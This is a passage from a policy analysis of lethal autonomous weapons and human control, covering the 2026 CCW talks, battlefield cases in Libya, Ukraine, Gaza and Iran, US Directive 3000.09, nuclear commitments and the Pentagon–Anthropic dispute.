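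In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch says it is disappointed that the report did not reflect all the progress of the talks, but calls it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. By then, more than 70 states were ready to start from the group's draft, up from 42 a year earlier.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members decide what to do with such a report at a review conference. The seventh ran in Geneva from Monday 16 November 2026 into the early hours of Saturday. Løvold (2026) reported on the negotiations in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, written for a newsletter on the laws of war.

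Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the halfway point. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that diplomats have not agreed on. Through Friday night the supporters gave up one term after another to win over Russia and the United States. The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Under the text at about two in the morning, states would still negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three.

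The conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". It did not fix what the instrument would contain or whether it would be binding.

In a statement quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. The Swiss view has some merit, because the group's previous task was to formulate elements of an instrument and its new one is to draft the instrument itself. But the new mandate leaves every difficult question open, and a single state can still block an answer to any of them. Løvold concluded that states wanting binding rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. States have already used separate negotiations to produce the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions,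 though the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

No international rule therefore requires a human in or on the loop, and national positions remain the main guide to what each government will allow. The last column of the table refers to the moment the weapon fires.

| Government or body | Text and date | Standard based on the loop? | What it rejects or requires | Can a human be out of the loop? |
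|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Policy, June 2022; internal rules, November 2024 | No | Requires "context-appropriate human involvement" | Yes, with limits set beforehand |
| France | Ethics committee opinion, April 2021 | No | Rejects weapons that can change their own rules and attack without a commander's assessment | Yes, within a commander's limits |
| Netherlands | Advisory reports, October 2015 and December 2021 | Yes, the "wider loop" | Requires meaningful control, which planning can provide | Yes, if people control the planning |
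| Germany | Statement, April 2018; coalition agreement, 2021 | No | Rejects lethal weapons completely beyond human control | Not specified |
| China | Working papers, April 2018 and 2022 | No, but the ability to stop the weapon is decisive | Rejects weapons that meet all five conditions | Unclear; such weapons mostly fall between its two groups |
| Russia | Working paper, 2019 | No | Leaves the form of control to each state | Yes, if the state so decides |
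| Israel | Statement in Geneva, September 2026 | No | Accepts judgment through design, planning and activation | Yes |
| India | AI framework, October 2024 | No | General principles such as reliability | Not specified |
| South Korea | Joint draft rules, 2023 | No | Rejects weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Yes, with limits on use |
| NATO | AI principles, October 2021 | No | Requires the ability to disengage or deactivate | Not specified |
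| Geneva expert group | Draft, December 2025 | No | Requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Yes, with limits on use |

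## The three categories in combat, from Libya to Ukraine and Iran

In March 2021, UN experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described fighting in 2020, when the government in Tripoli drove back the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. They wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's retreating troops and convoys. One of the weapons they named was the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that blows itself up on its target. The experts called it a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data link to its operator.

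The experts did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, although news stories called this the first killing of people by an autonomous machine. The experts' account covered remotely piloted aircraft as well as autonomous weapons, and they did not explain how they knew which mode the Kargu-2's operators had used. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised both a manual and an autonomous mode. Its chief executive later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

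An operator may have picked out each vehicle on video and left the Kargu-2 to finish the attack, with a human in the loop. The drone may instead have searched for targets by itself, with a human out of the loop. Wreckage can prove that a Kargu-2 was in Libya, but it rarely shows whether an operator or the drone chose the target. The claim that the drone attacked people autonomously therefore remains an allegation.

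### Why jamming favours autonomy

A radio-controlled attack drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands. An enemy can drown out the commands by transmitting noise on the same frequency. In open air a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a jammer beside the target gains an advantage as the drone approaches. Suppose the drone is 5 kilometres from its pilot's transmitter and 500 metres from an equally powerful jammer. At the drone, the noise is stronger than the commands by a factor of

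(5,000 ÷ 500)² = 100

The link therefore tends to fail near the end of the flight, when the pilot would approve the attack or call it off. A drone that needs approval then cannot attack, and the pilot can no longer stop one that attacks unless vetoed. To hit a target anyway, an army must choose it before the link fails or let software choose it.

Drones can also withstand jamming without autonomy. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that trail a long optical fibre, which radio noise cannot affect, so the pilot stays in control until impact. But the spool adds weight and limits the range, and the fibre can snag or break.

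Terminal guidance is a compromise between a pilot and an autonomous weapon:

1. The pilot flies the drone by radio until the target appears on the video.
2. The pilot marks the target, which tells the software which patch of the image to follow.
3. In each new frame, the software looks for the closest match to that patch and steers towards it.
4. The drone carries on until impact, with or without a radio link.

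This keeps a human in the loop for the choice of target, much as with the AMRAAM missile, but the human may have no veto afterwards. A drone flying at 20 metres a second that loses its link 400 metres from the target flies without human control for 20 seconds. In that time a civilian could walk up to the vehicle, or smoke could cause the software to follow the wrong object. The risk is smaller than with a drone that searches for its own targets, because a person has at least seen the target.

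In a 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about seven drones for each hit without autonomous navigation and fewer than two with it.

Gerald Mako writes in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that drones without a live link to a person have become fairly common in Ukraine. Officially, the country does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Mako adds that Ukraine prohibits using AI in the final stage of an interception. This is hard to reconcile with terminal guidance, unless the rule covers choosing a target but not steering towards one.

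### The test near Bakhmut

A Ukrainian manufacturer says that its drones have already gone further than terminal guidance. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the chief executive of Aero Center, described a test to a reporter at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London. The resulting story, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), appeared on 10 June. (In 2021 the same magazine had reported that drones "may have" attacked people autonomously in Libya.)

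According to SOFX, a military news site, ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a chosen area between Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode". From then on, their software searched for targets and attacked them, and nobody could watch or intervene. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, according to Tom's Hardware. Human pilots later flew other drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

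If this is accurate, humans were clearly out of the loop, because the operators had chosen the area but not the soldiers or the truck. Software that attacks everything it detects will also attack soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, whom the laws of war protect.

But the evidence is thin. The claim comes from one person, who makes drones for a living, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. There was no video from the attacking drones, so the later flights could show that people were dead but not what the software had recognised or whether it had attacked anything else. The date is also uncertain. Mako puts the test around the middle of 2024, while SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, although Russia was attacking Chasiv Yar in mid-2024.

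But in March 2026, Aero Center and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times had said they always left the final decision to strike to a person, according to an article in Air Force Times. Kokhanovskyy called the test a one-off, so the company's statement may still be true of its ordinary products. One Ukrainian quoted in the article gave a practical reason for keeping people involved, saying that automatic targeting found fewer than half the targets because the rest were camouflaged.

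### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for a Russian drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, because investigators recovered the drone's computer. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the findings, which The New York Times first reported. Operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station. Its software, which developers had trained to recognise propane tanks, was supposed to find a target there by itself on the last part of the flight. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

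Ukrainian specialists had found no remote-control antennas on drones of this kind. They found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and is meant for robots and machine vision. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was genuine and said it did not sell the part in Russia. Such a computer could be used only for navigation, so its presence does not prove that a drone chose its own target. The stored data, which were unencrypted, are stronger evidence because the researchers found pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the system should attack.

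Most of this account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, but it rests on physical evidence that outsiders can examine. Bondar called the incident the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) uses the case to argue that existing law is inadequate in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. The operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and once a drone has lost contact, liability can depend only on what people did before launch. Criminal law usually requires intent, so a commander may escape punishment for deaths that nobody foresaw.

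That is a serious problem for many autonomous attacks, but less so for this one. People decided to send an explosive drone at fuel tanks in a city, where the danger to bystanders was obvious. Schmitt and Thurnher would hold them responsible for that decision whether or not software steered the drone. As far as anyone has reported, the software failed to avoid a building, an error pilots also make, and did not mistake a person for a propane tank.

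Mako warns that autonomous weapons may leave few operator logs or video recordings, which would make violations harder to prove and easier to deny. The Bakhmut test supports this. In Zaporizhzhia, though, investigators learned more about the drone's instructions from its memory than they might have from the wreckage of a piloted drone. Developers could prevent this in future by encrypting the memory.

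### Lavender and the twenty-second review

Other software only recommends targets, which a person approves and a crew then attacks. These arrangements nominally keep a human in the loop, so the dispute is about what the approval consists of.

The best-known example is Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza after the war began in October 2023. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call described it in April 2024, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026) retells their main findings. Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It eventually produced a list of about 37,000 people. Officers approved its use about two weeks into the war, after checking a sample and finding that about 10% of the identifications were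 wrong.

A rating makes someone a target only once a person has set a threshold. Lowering the threshold adds the names the software is least certain about to the list. The choice of threshold can therefore affect more people than any single approval.

One officer told +972 of spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking the target's sex would not have caught any man the software had confused with a militant, perhaps because he had a similar name or the militant's old phone.

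The Israeli military disputed this account in a statement to The Guardian. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, because the officers were describing what they did in practice and the military was mostly describing its rules. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because they have no records of individual reviews.

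Gordon groups Lavender with almost completely autonomous weapons. That is wrong by the definitions used for weapons, because people approved the names and other people carried out the bombing. But if the people approving the names cannot detect the likely mistakes, their approval adds little to the software's recommendation.

The arithmetic also suggests that the short reviews were not forced on anyone. For the whole list, the total time would be

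37,000 × 20 seconds ≈ 206 hours

That is about five weeks of work for one officer at 40 hours a week. Spending ten minutes on each name would take about 6,170 hours, or just over 15 weeks for ten officers. An air defence crew may have 12 seconds because a missile is approaching, but a list of people to attack has no such deadline, at least until a particular person appears where forces can strike. If the officers' account is right, someone decided that speed or numbers mattered more than longer checks.

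### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 156 to 175. The lowest count includes 120 children and 26 teachers (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). Satellite images show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

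A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, the mission concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building, and rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the base had hit it by accident. The failure was therefore in the choice of target. That finding does not establish how the school came to be a target or what role software played.

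The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October, so the explanations come mainly from anonymous sources. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign, who blamed people. They said the base would have been on a target list that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, had built up over decades, and that analysts had missed the new walls and separate entrance. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, one analyst did flag changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets.

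By October, Bloomberg's sources were describing a larger role for software. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises their account. Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, then included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing harm to civilians never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the specialists' role.

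Maven, built by the data company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, intercepted communications and other information into one view of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes munitions, according to a talk by the Pentagon's chief AI officer, reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. According to Albergotti, it can also suggest targets, and officers can plan a strike by clicking and dragging on a screen.

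The two explanations are compatible, because people entered or kept a wrong label, and software relying on that label could have repeated the mistake in a recommendation. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. But nobody has shown that the military ran such a check. People have also made similar mistakes without such software. Lawfare compares Minab with a US strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, and blames the Pentagon rather than the involvement of AI.

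Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and the Air Force Times article repeated. These figures are probably not relevant to Minab, where the problem was an old label on a building.

Speed may be more relevant. Just Security cites reports that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven. That is an average of one every 86 seconds:

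86,400 ÷ 1,000 = 86.4

This is not the time anyone spent on the school, since many teams could have worked at once, and Albergotti's sources said that reviewers normally check listed targets again in the last day or two before a strike. But if each target needed an hour of checking, 1,000 targets would need 1,000 hours, and software that produces the list faster does not shorten the checking. Just Security also mentions reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If those reports are right, the commanders had the reviewers' judgment and overrode it.

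Much of the early speculation concerned Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Claude is one component of Maven (Defense One, 2026) and, according to Albergotti, scans and summarises documents. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026), which reported on the Pentagon's investigation, says instead that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Nobody has publicly established that Claude had anything to do with the school.

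Several people have answered questions about AI by pointing to the human in the loop. Central Command's Admiral Brad Cooper said humans keep the final decision on targets, according to Newswav's *Concerns raised over US military 'using AI' in Iran war*. David Petraeus, a retired general, believed a person had made the final call at Minab. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the strike did not cross the company's red lines, whether or not the military had used Claude, because "a human made that final call, not Claude".

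Even if all three are right, that would not show that anybody checked the target properly. In Article 36's example, a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on also makes the final call. Democratic members of Congress asked a better question in a March letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, quoted by Common Dreams: whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified that this was accurate.

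On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI in Washington. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. The witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate* (Oliverio, 2026). The experiments on automation bias support that concern in general, but the witnesses did not have the Pentagon's findings on Minab.

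Those findings could show what the person who approved the strike saw on the screen, how old the pictures were and how long the review took. In October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections.

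## United States policy after 2012: reviews, revision and the order to rewrite

The Board returned to the subject in June 2016 with its *Summer Study on Autonomy*. Ruth David and Paul Nielsen led the panel, which concluded that the Pentagon had to act at once to make more use of autonomy and to prepare for enemies who used it. The 2012 task force had also wanted more autonomy, but devoted much of its report to explaining why existing systems worked badly. By 2016 companies were testing self-driving cars on public roads, and the Board worried mainly that the Pentagon would adopt such technology too slowly while its rivals bought it.

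The Board also changed its definition of autonomy. In 2012 an automatic action could count as autonomous. The 2016 definition required a system to be able to devise different courses of action and choose among them, based on its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. A system that followed fixed rules was only automated. The Phalanx gun would probably count as automated under the 2016 definition, although Directive 3000.09 classes it as an autonomous weapon when it selects its own targets.

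The 2012 report was mostly about unmanned vehicles, but the 2016 study gave equal standing to "autonomy at rest", meaning software that plans, analyses or recommends without moving anything. The study also went further on testing, because it predicted that some software would keep learning after delivery, so a test done before delivery would describe a system that had since changed. Like the 2012 report, it proposed no rule about who must approve an attack, which remained a matter for the directive.

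### The 2023 revision

The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 on 25 January 2023. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an article for the Pentagon's own news service, Garamone (2023) attributed the update to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment, and wrote that the core of the policy had not changed. Breaking Defense, a trade news site, reported that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24 without any major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

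The rule that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" did not change. According to the Congressional Research Service, this requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon.

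The changes are in the details of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023):

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon that a person can stop | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | One discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks; a model of tank does not qualify |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time and geographic area |
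| What an exempt supervised defence may protect | Crewed platforms and staffed bases | The same, plus deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| What an exempt supervised defence may select | Anything except humans | Materiel |
| Points to check before development and before fielding | Five and six | Seven and seven |
| Grounds for a waiver | "Urgent military operational need" | "Urgent military need" |

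The new name for supervised weapons makes no practical difference. The Pentagon also dropped "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so a computer cannot supervise the weapon.

The definition of a specific target group rules out the loose reading of the 2012 text, under which a weapon would have counted as semi-autonomous if an operator had selected only a type of target. If an operator tells a weapon to find and destroy any tank of a certain model, the weapon is autonomous.

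The Pentagon kept the three exemptions from the senior review, with some changes, and added a fourth for operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels and select only materiel. A Phalanx on an uncrewed boat would therefore no longer need the review. This exemption is looser than the one for crewed ships because it does not require the attack to be fast or massed. The directive takes the word "materiel" from the Pentagon's military dictionary, which has long counted ships, tanks and aircraft as materiel, so an exempt weapon may apparently select a crewed aircraft but not a person on foot.

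The Pentagon made the policy stricter in one respect. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the review unless another exemption applies, even if its crews expect to approve every shot.

In 2012 the deputy secretary of defense could waive everything except the legal review. The 2023 waiver covers the whole section on senior reviews, including its legal checks. It does not cover a separate section that requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews of their weapons. A weapon exempted from senior review would still need a lawyer's opinion, but the three officials would not have to see it.

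The one-page flowchart helps programme managers determine whether a weapon needs the review. The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group includes officials who deal with policy, research, purchasing, law, AI and testing, and officers from the Joint Staff. It can advise a service before a review and supports the officials who conduct it. Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, told reporters that the approval requirements had not changed and senior reviewers still made the decision, according to Breaking Defense. Lawfare valued the added clarity about which weapons need more scrutiny. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the text showed that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the policy an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

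### An illustrative case: one weapon goes through the senior review

Suppose the Army wants a hypothetical drone that hunts mobile missile launchers. It flies to a rectangle of 10 by 20 kilometres, searches it by camera for up to 45 minutes and dives on any vehicle that its software recognises as a certain model of launcher. It has no radio link because the Army expects the enemy to jam one.

1. **Scope.** The drone is armed and guides itself, and it is not a mine or a cyber weapon, so the directive applies.
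2. **Category.** The operator chooses a model of launcher and an area, which is not a specific target group. The drone is autonomous. Against one battery that a scout had just found on a particular road, it might have counted as semi-autonomous.
3. **Exemptions.** None applies, because the drone attacks instead of defending, nobody supervises it and its force is lethal.
4. **Request.** The Army can first ask the working group what problems the reviewers are likely to raise. It then sends its request to the Under Secretary for Policy.
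5. **Review before formal development.** The Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs check seven points. The design must allow appropriate human judgment, keep to the intended time and area, account for risks to anything that is not a target, and minimise failures. There must also be plans for realistic testing, plans for following the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and a preliminary legal review.
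6. **Development and testing.** The testers look for unexpected behaviour and simulate an enemy who uses decoys or paints vehicles differently.
7. **Review before fielding.** The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the one for Research and Engineering. Plans are no longer enough. The Army has to show that the displays and training work, that it can reprogram the drone quickly if it misbehaves, and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings that could make it fail. A full legal review must be complete.
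8. **Changes.** If the Army later wants the drone to attack fuel lorries, or to hunt launchers in a city, the difference is probably large enough to require both reviews again.

In this case, the commander exercises the human judgment by choosing the rectangle and the hour. A human is out of the loop when the drone dives, and nothing in the seven points at either stage rules that out.

The risk to other vehicles shows what the reviewers would have to weigh. Say the rectangle contains 4 launchers and 200 civilian lorries, and the software recognises 90% of launchers but mistakes 1% of lorries for one. With enough drones to attack everything the software picks out, the expected results are

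4 × 0.90 = 3.6 launchers

200 × 0.01 = 2 lorries

About 36% of the attacks would hit a civilian lorry (2 ÷ 5.6). If the commander chose an area with only 20 lorries, the expected number hit would fall to 0.2 and the share to about 5% (0.2 ÷ 3.8). The software is the same in both places, so to judge whether the weapon is acceptable, the reviewers need to know where commanders will send it as well as how accurate it is.

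The Pentagon does not set a maximum for either figure. It tells the under secretary for research to prioritise research on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets.

Early work can proceed without the reviews because formal development begins only after a preliminary design review or, for the largest programmes, a later milestone. "Fielding" excludes tests and experiments but includes giving troops a prototype to use in operations.

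### How many weapons have needed the review

In 2019, seven years after issuing the directive, the Pentagon said that no weapon had needed the senior review. The services may have been avoiding autonomous weapons, perhaps because some officers wrongly thought the policy banned them, or the exemptions may have covered everything the services wanted. The review had never been used, so it was unclear how strict it was.

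The Pentagon has been reluctant to update the figure. In September 2023 a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. In June 2026 DefenseScoop (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" on the subject.

The Congressional Research Service lists three laws in which Congress has required the Pentagon to tell it more about autonomous weapons. Under the two earlier laws, the secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and must report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The most recent, the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires a notice within 30 days of each waiver that gives the reason for it, describes the weapon and states the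 expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, so the public may learn that a waiver exists without learning much about the weapon.

### Where the United States does promise a human in the loop

Unlike the directive, the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, committed the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The commitment covers actions that inform those decisions as well as those that carry them out, so it should apply to the people who assess a warning of attack, not only to the president and the launch crews.

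In this setting, "in the loop" refers to the decision to launch. An American intercontinental missile cannot be recalled after launch, so nobody is on the loop during its flight. The promise also doesn't guarantee enough time or good information. A missile from Russia would reach the United States in about half an hour, and officers would spend part of that time confirming the warning. If software mislabelled a satellite's readings, the president would be much like the captain of the Vincennes, with full authority to decide but false information.

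Congress included a statement of policy in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires "positive human actions". The provision uses the word "should" and sets no penalty, but a president cannot withdraw a law as easily as a policy document.

Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States in 2022, promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The commitment appeared in a joint paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain's defence AI strategy of June 2022 also promised that nuclear weapons would stay under "human political control". China's president, Xi Jinping, and President Joe Biden affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear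 weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Their wording is narrower than that of the 2022 joint paper because it does not mention the information on which the decision depends.

These are political commitments that no outsider can verify. Wider agreement has also been hard to reach. In February 2023 the United States included human control of nuclear weapons in a draft declaration on military AI, but dropped it from the November 2023 version, which 58 states had endorsed a year later.

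Governments have found it easier to promise a human in the loop for nuclear weapons than for other weapons, probably for practical reasons. A nuclear launch is a single decision with immense consequences that leaders want to make themselves, whereas using a ship's gun may require dozens of decisions a minute, too many for a person to approve.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an order requiring companies that sell AI models to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic, the maker of Claude and a supplier of software to the Pentagon, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

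Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in either use. It wanted the model for "all lawful purposes" and thought Anthropic's conditions could endanger military operations and troops. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that current AI was not reliable enough to power such weapons without putting troops and civilians at risk, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI could do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Amodei was willing to keep working with the Pentagon but would not drop the two limits.

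On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The war with Iran began the next day, and American forces used Claude in it.

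If the Pentagon had no interest in fully autonomous weapons, a ban on using Claude for them would hardly have constrained it at the time. The dispute was therefore mainly about who should set the limits. The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight, since a private company answers to neither voters nor Congress, and that a commander needs to know that a tool will still be available in the middle of a war.

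But Parnell's assurance was weaker than the contract terms it was meant to replace. Fully autonomous weapons are lawful in the United States, and the Pentagon can revise the directive that restricts them, so "any lawful use" would include them as soon as officials wanted them. Amodei's argument about reliability also depends on the task, since a model unfit to pick out fighters in a city might be good enough to recognise an incoming missile.

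The language used in the dispute made it harder to resolve. The directive classifies a supervised gun that shoots down missiles as an autonomous weapon, but many people would not call it "fully" autonomous. A contract that used the phrase "fully autonomous" without defining it would leave the two sides to argue over each case.

Some critics thought that neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic should settle the dispute. A letter described in Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) argued that protecting constitutional rights was Congress's job, not a private company's. It urged the committees to question Hegseth and request documents from the Pentagon, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was "deeply disturbed" by the reports. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, noted that the Congressional Research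 Service had given Congress another option, to wait for the courts to rule.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update of Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the policy had never before had a fixed revision cycle.

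The president's brief instructions require the update to account for rapidly changing AI, respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy. That policy calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to "take corrective action as needed". This is close to having a human on the loop, although the definition sets no time within which the person must be able to act. The text does not mention human judgment over the use of force.

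The memorandum also makes the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on or prevent its use. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the memorandum as a shift from putting careful governance first to putting speedy adoption first, which is a fair description of its priorities. Trump rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security along with its "associated guidance". This appears to include a framework that barred agencies from using AI to take humans out of the loop in nuclear decisions, a consequence that received less attention. The new memorandum does not mention nuclear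 weapons, though it provides for a classified annex that might. Congress's statement of policy on nuclear safeguards still stands.

A search of news reports and official sites on 6 December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no public text of a new directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without releasing it. It published the 2012 and 2023 directives. The law requires it to explain any change to the defence committees within 30 days, so it could not lawfully keep a new version from Congress for long. The 2023 directive remains the latest public statement of the policy.

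### Questions from Congress

A week after the memorandum, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) feared that a hurried update would weaken testing and human judgment, and asked six questions with a deadline of 26 June. They covered:

- how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including attacks that follow a recommendation from software;
- whether enemies might use accidents with autonomous weapons to cost the United States its bases abroad;
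- how the Pentagon would balance speed against the risk of enemy tampering;
- what protects civilians in countries that host American forces;
- whether allies know when such weapons are in their territory or passing through it;
- which staff work on preventing harm to civilians.

The second and third questions concern a danger that campaigners rarely discuss. An enemy who learned to deceive an American weapon could make it attack an ally's troops or a village near an American base, and the host government might then close the base. A rule that delays new weapons can therefore protect military power as well as civilians.

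Gallego had received no answer by the following week, though the deadline was still some days off. But a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is wrong, because the directive does not require a human in the loop. Campaigners and officers had made the same mistake for years, but now the Pentagon was using it to reassure people while it was supposed to be rewriting the policy.

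Several senators wanted to put limits into law. According to MeriTalk, Elissa Slotkin's bill would prohibit lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorisation, which would require a human in the loop. Adam Schiff's bill would give a designated commander final authority over any use of force by autonomous or semi-autonomous AI weapons. It is less strict, because a commander who could stop an attack but did not have to approve it might satisfy its wording. Both bills would have to make some allowance for air defence. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would restrict the use of AI in fully autonomous weapons, nuclear decisions and domestic surveillance.

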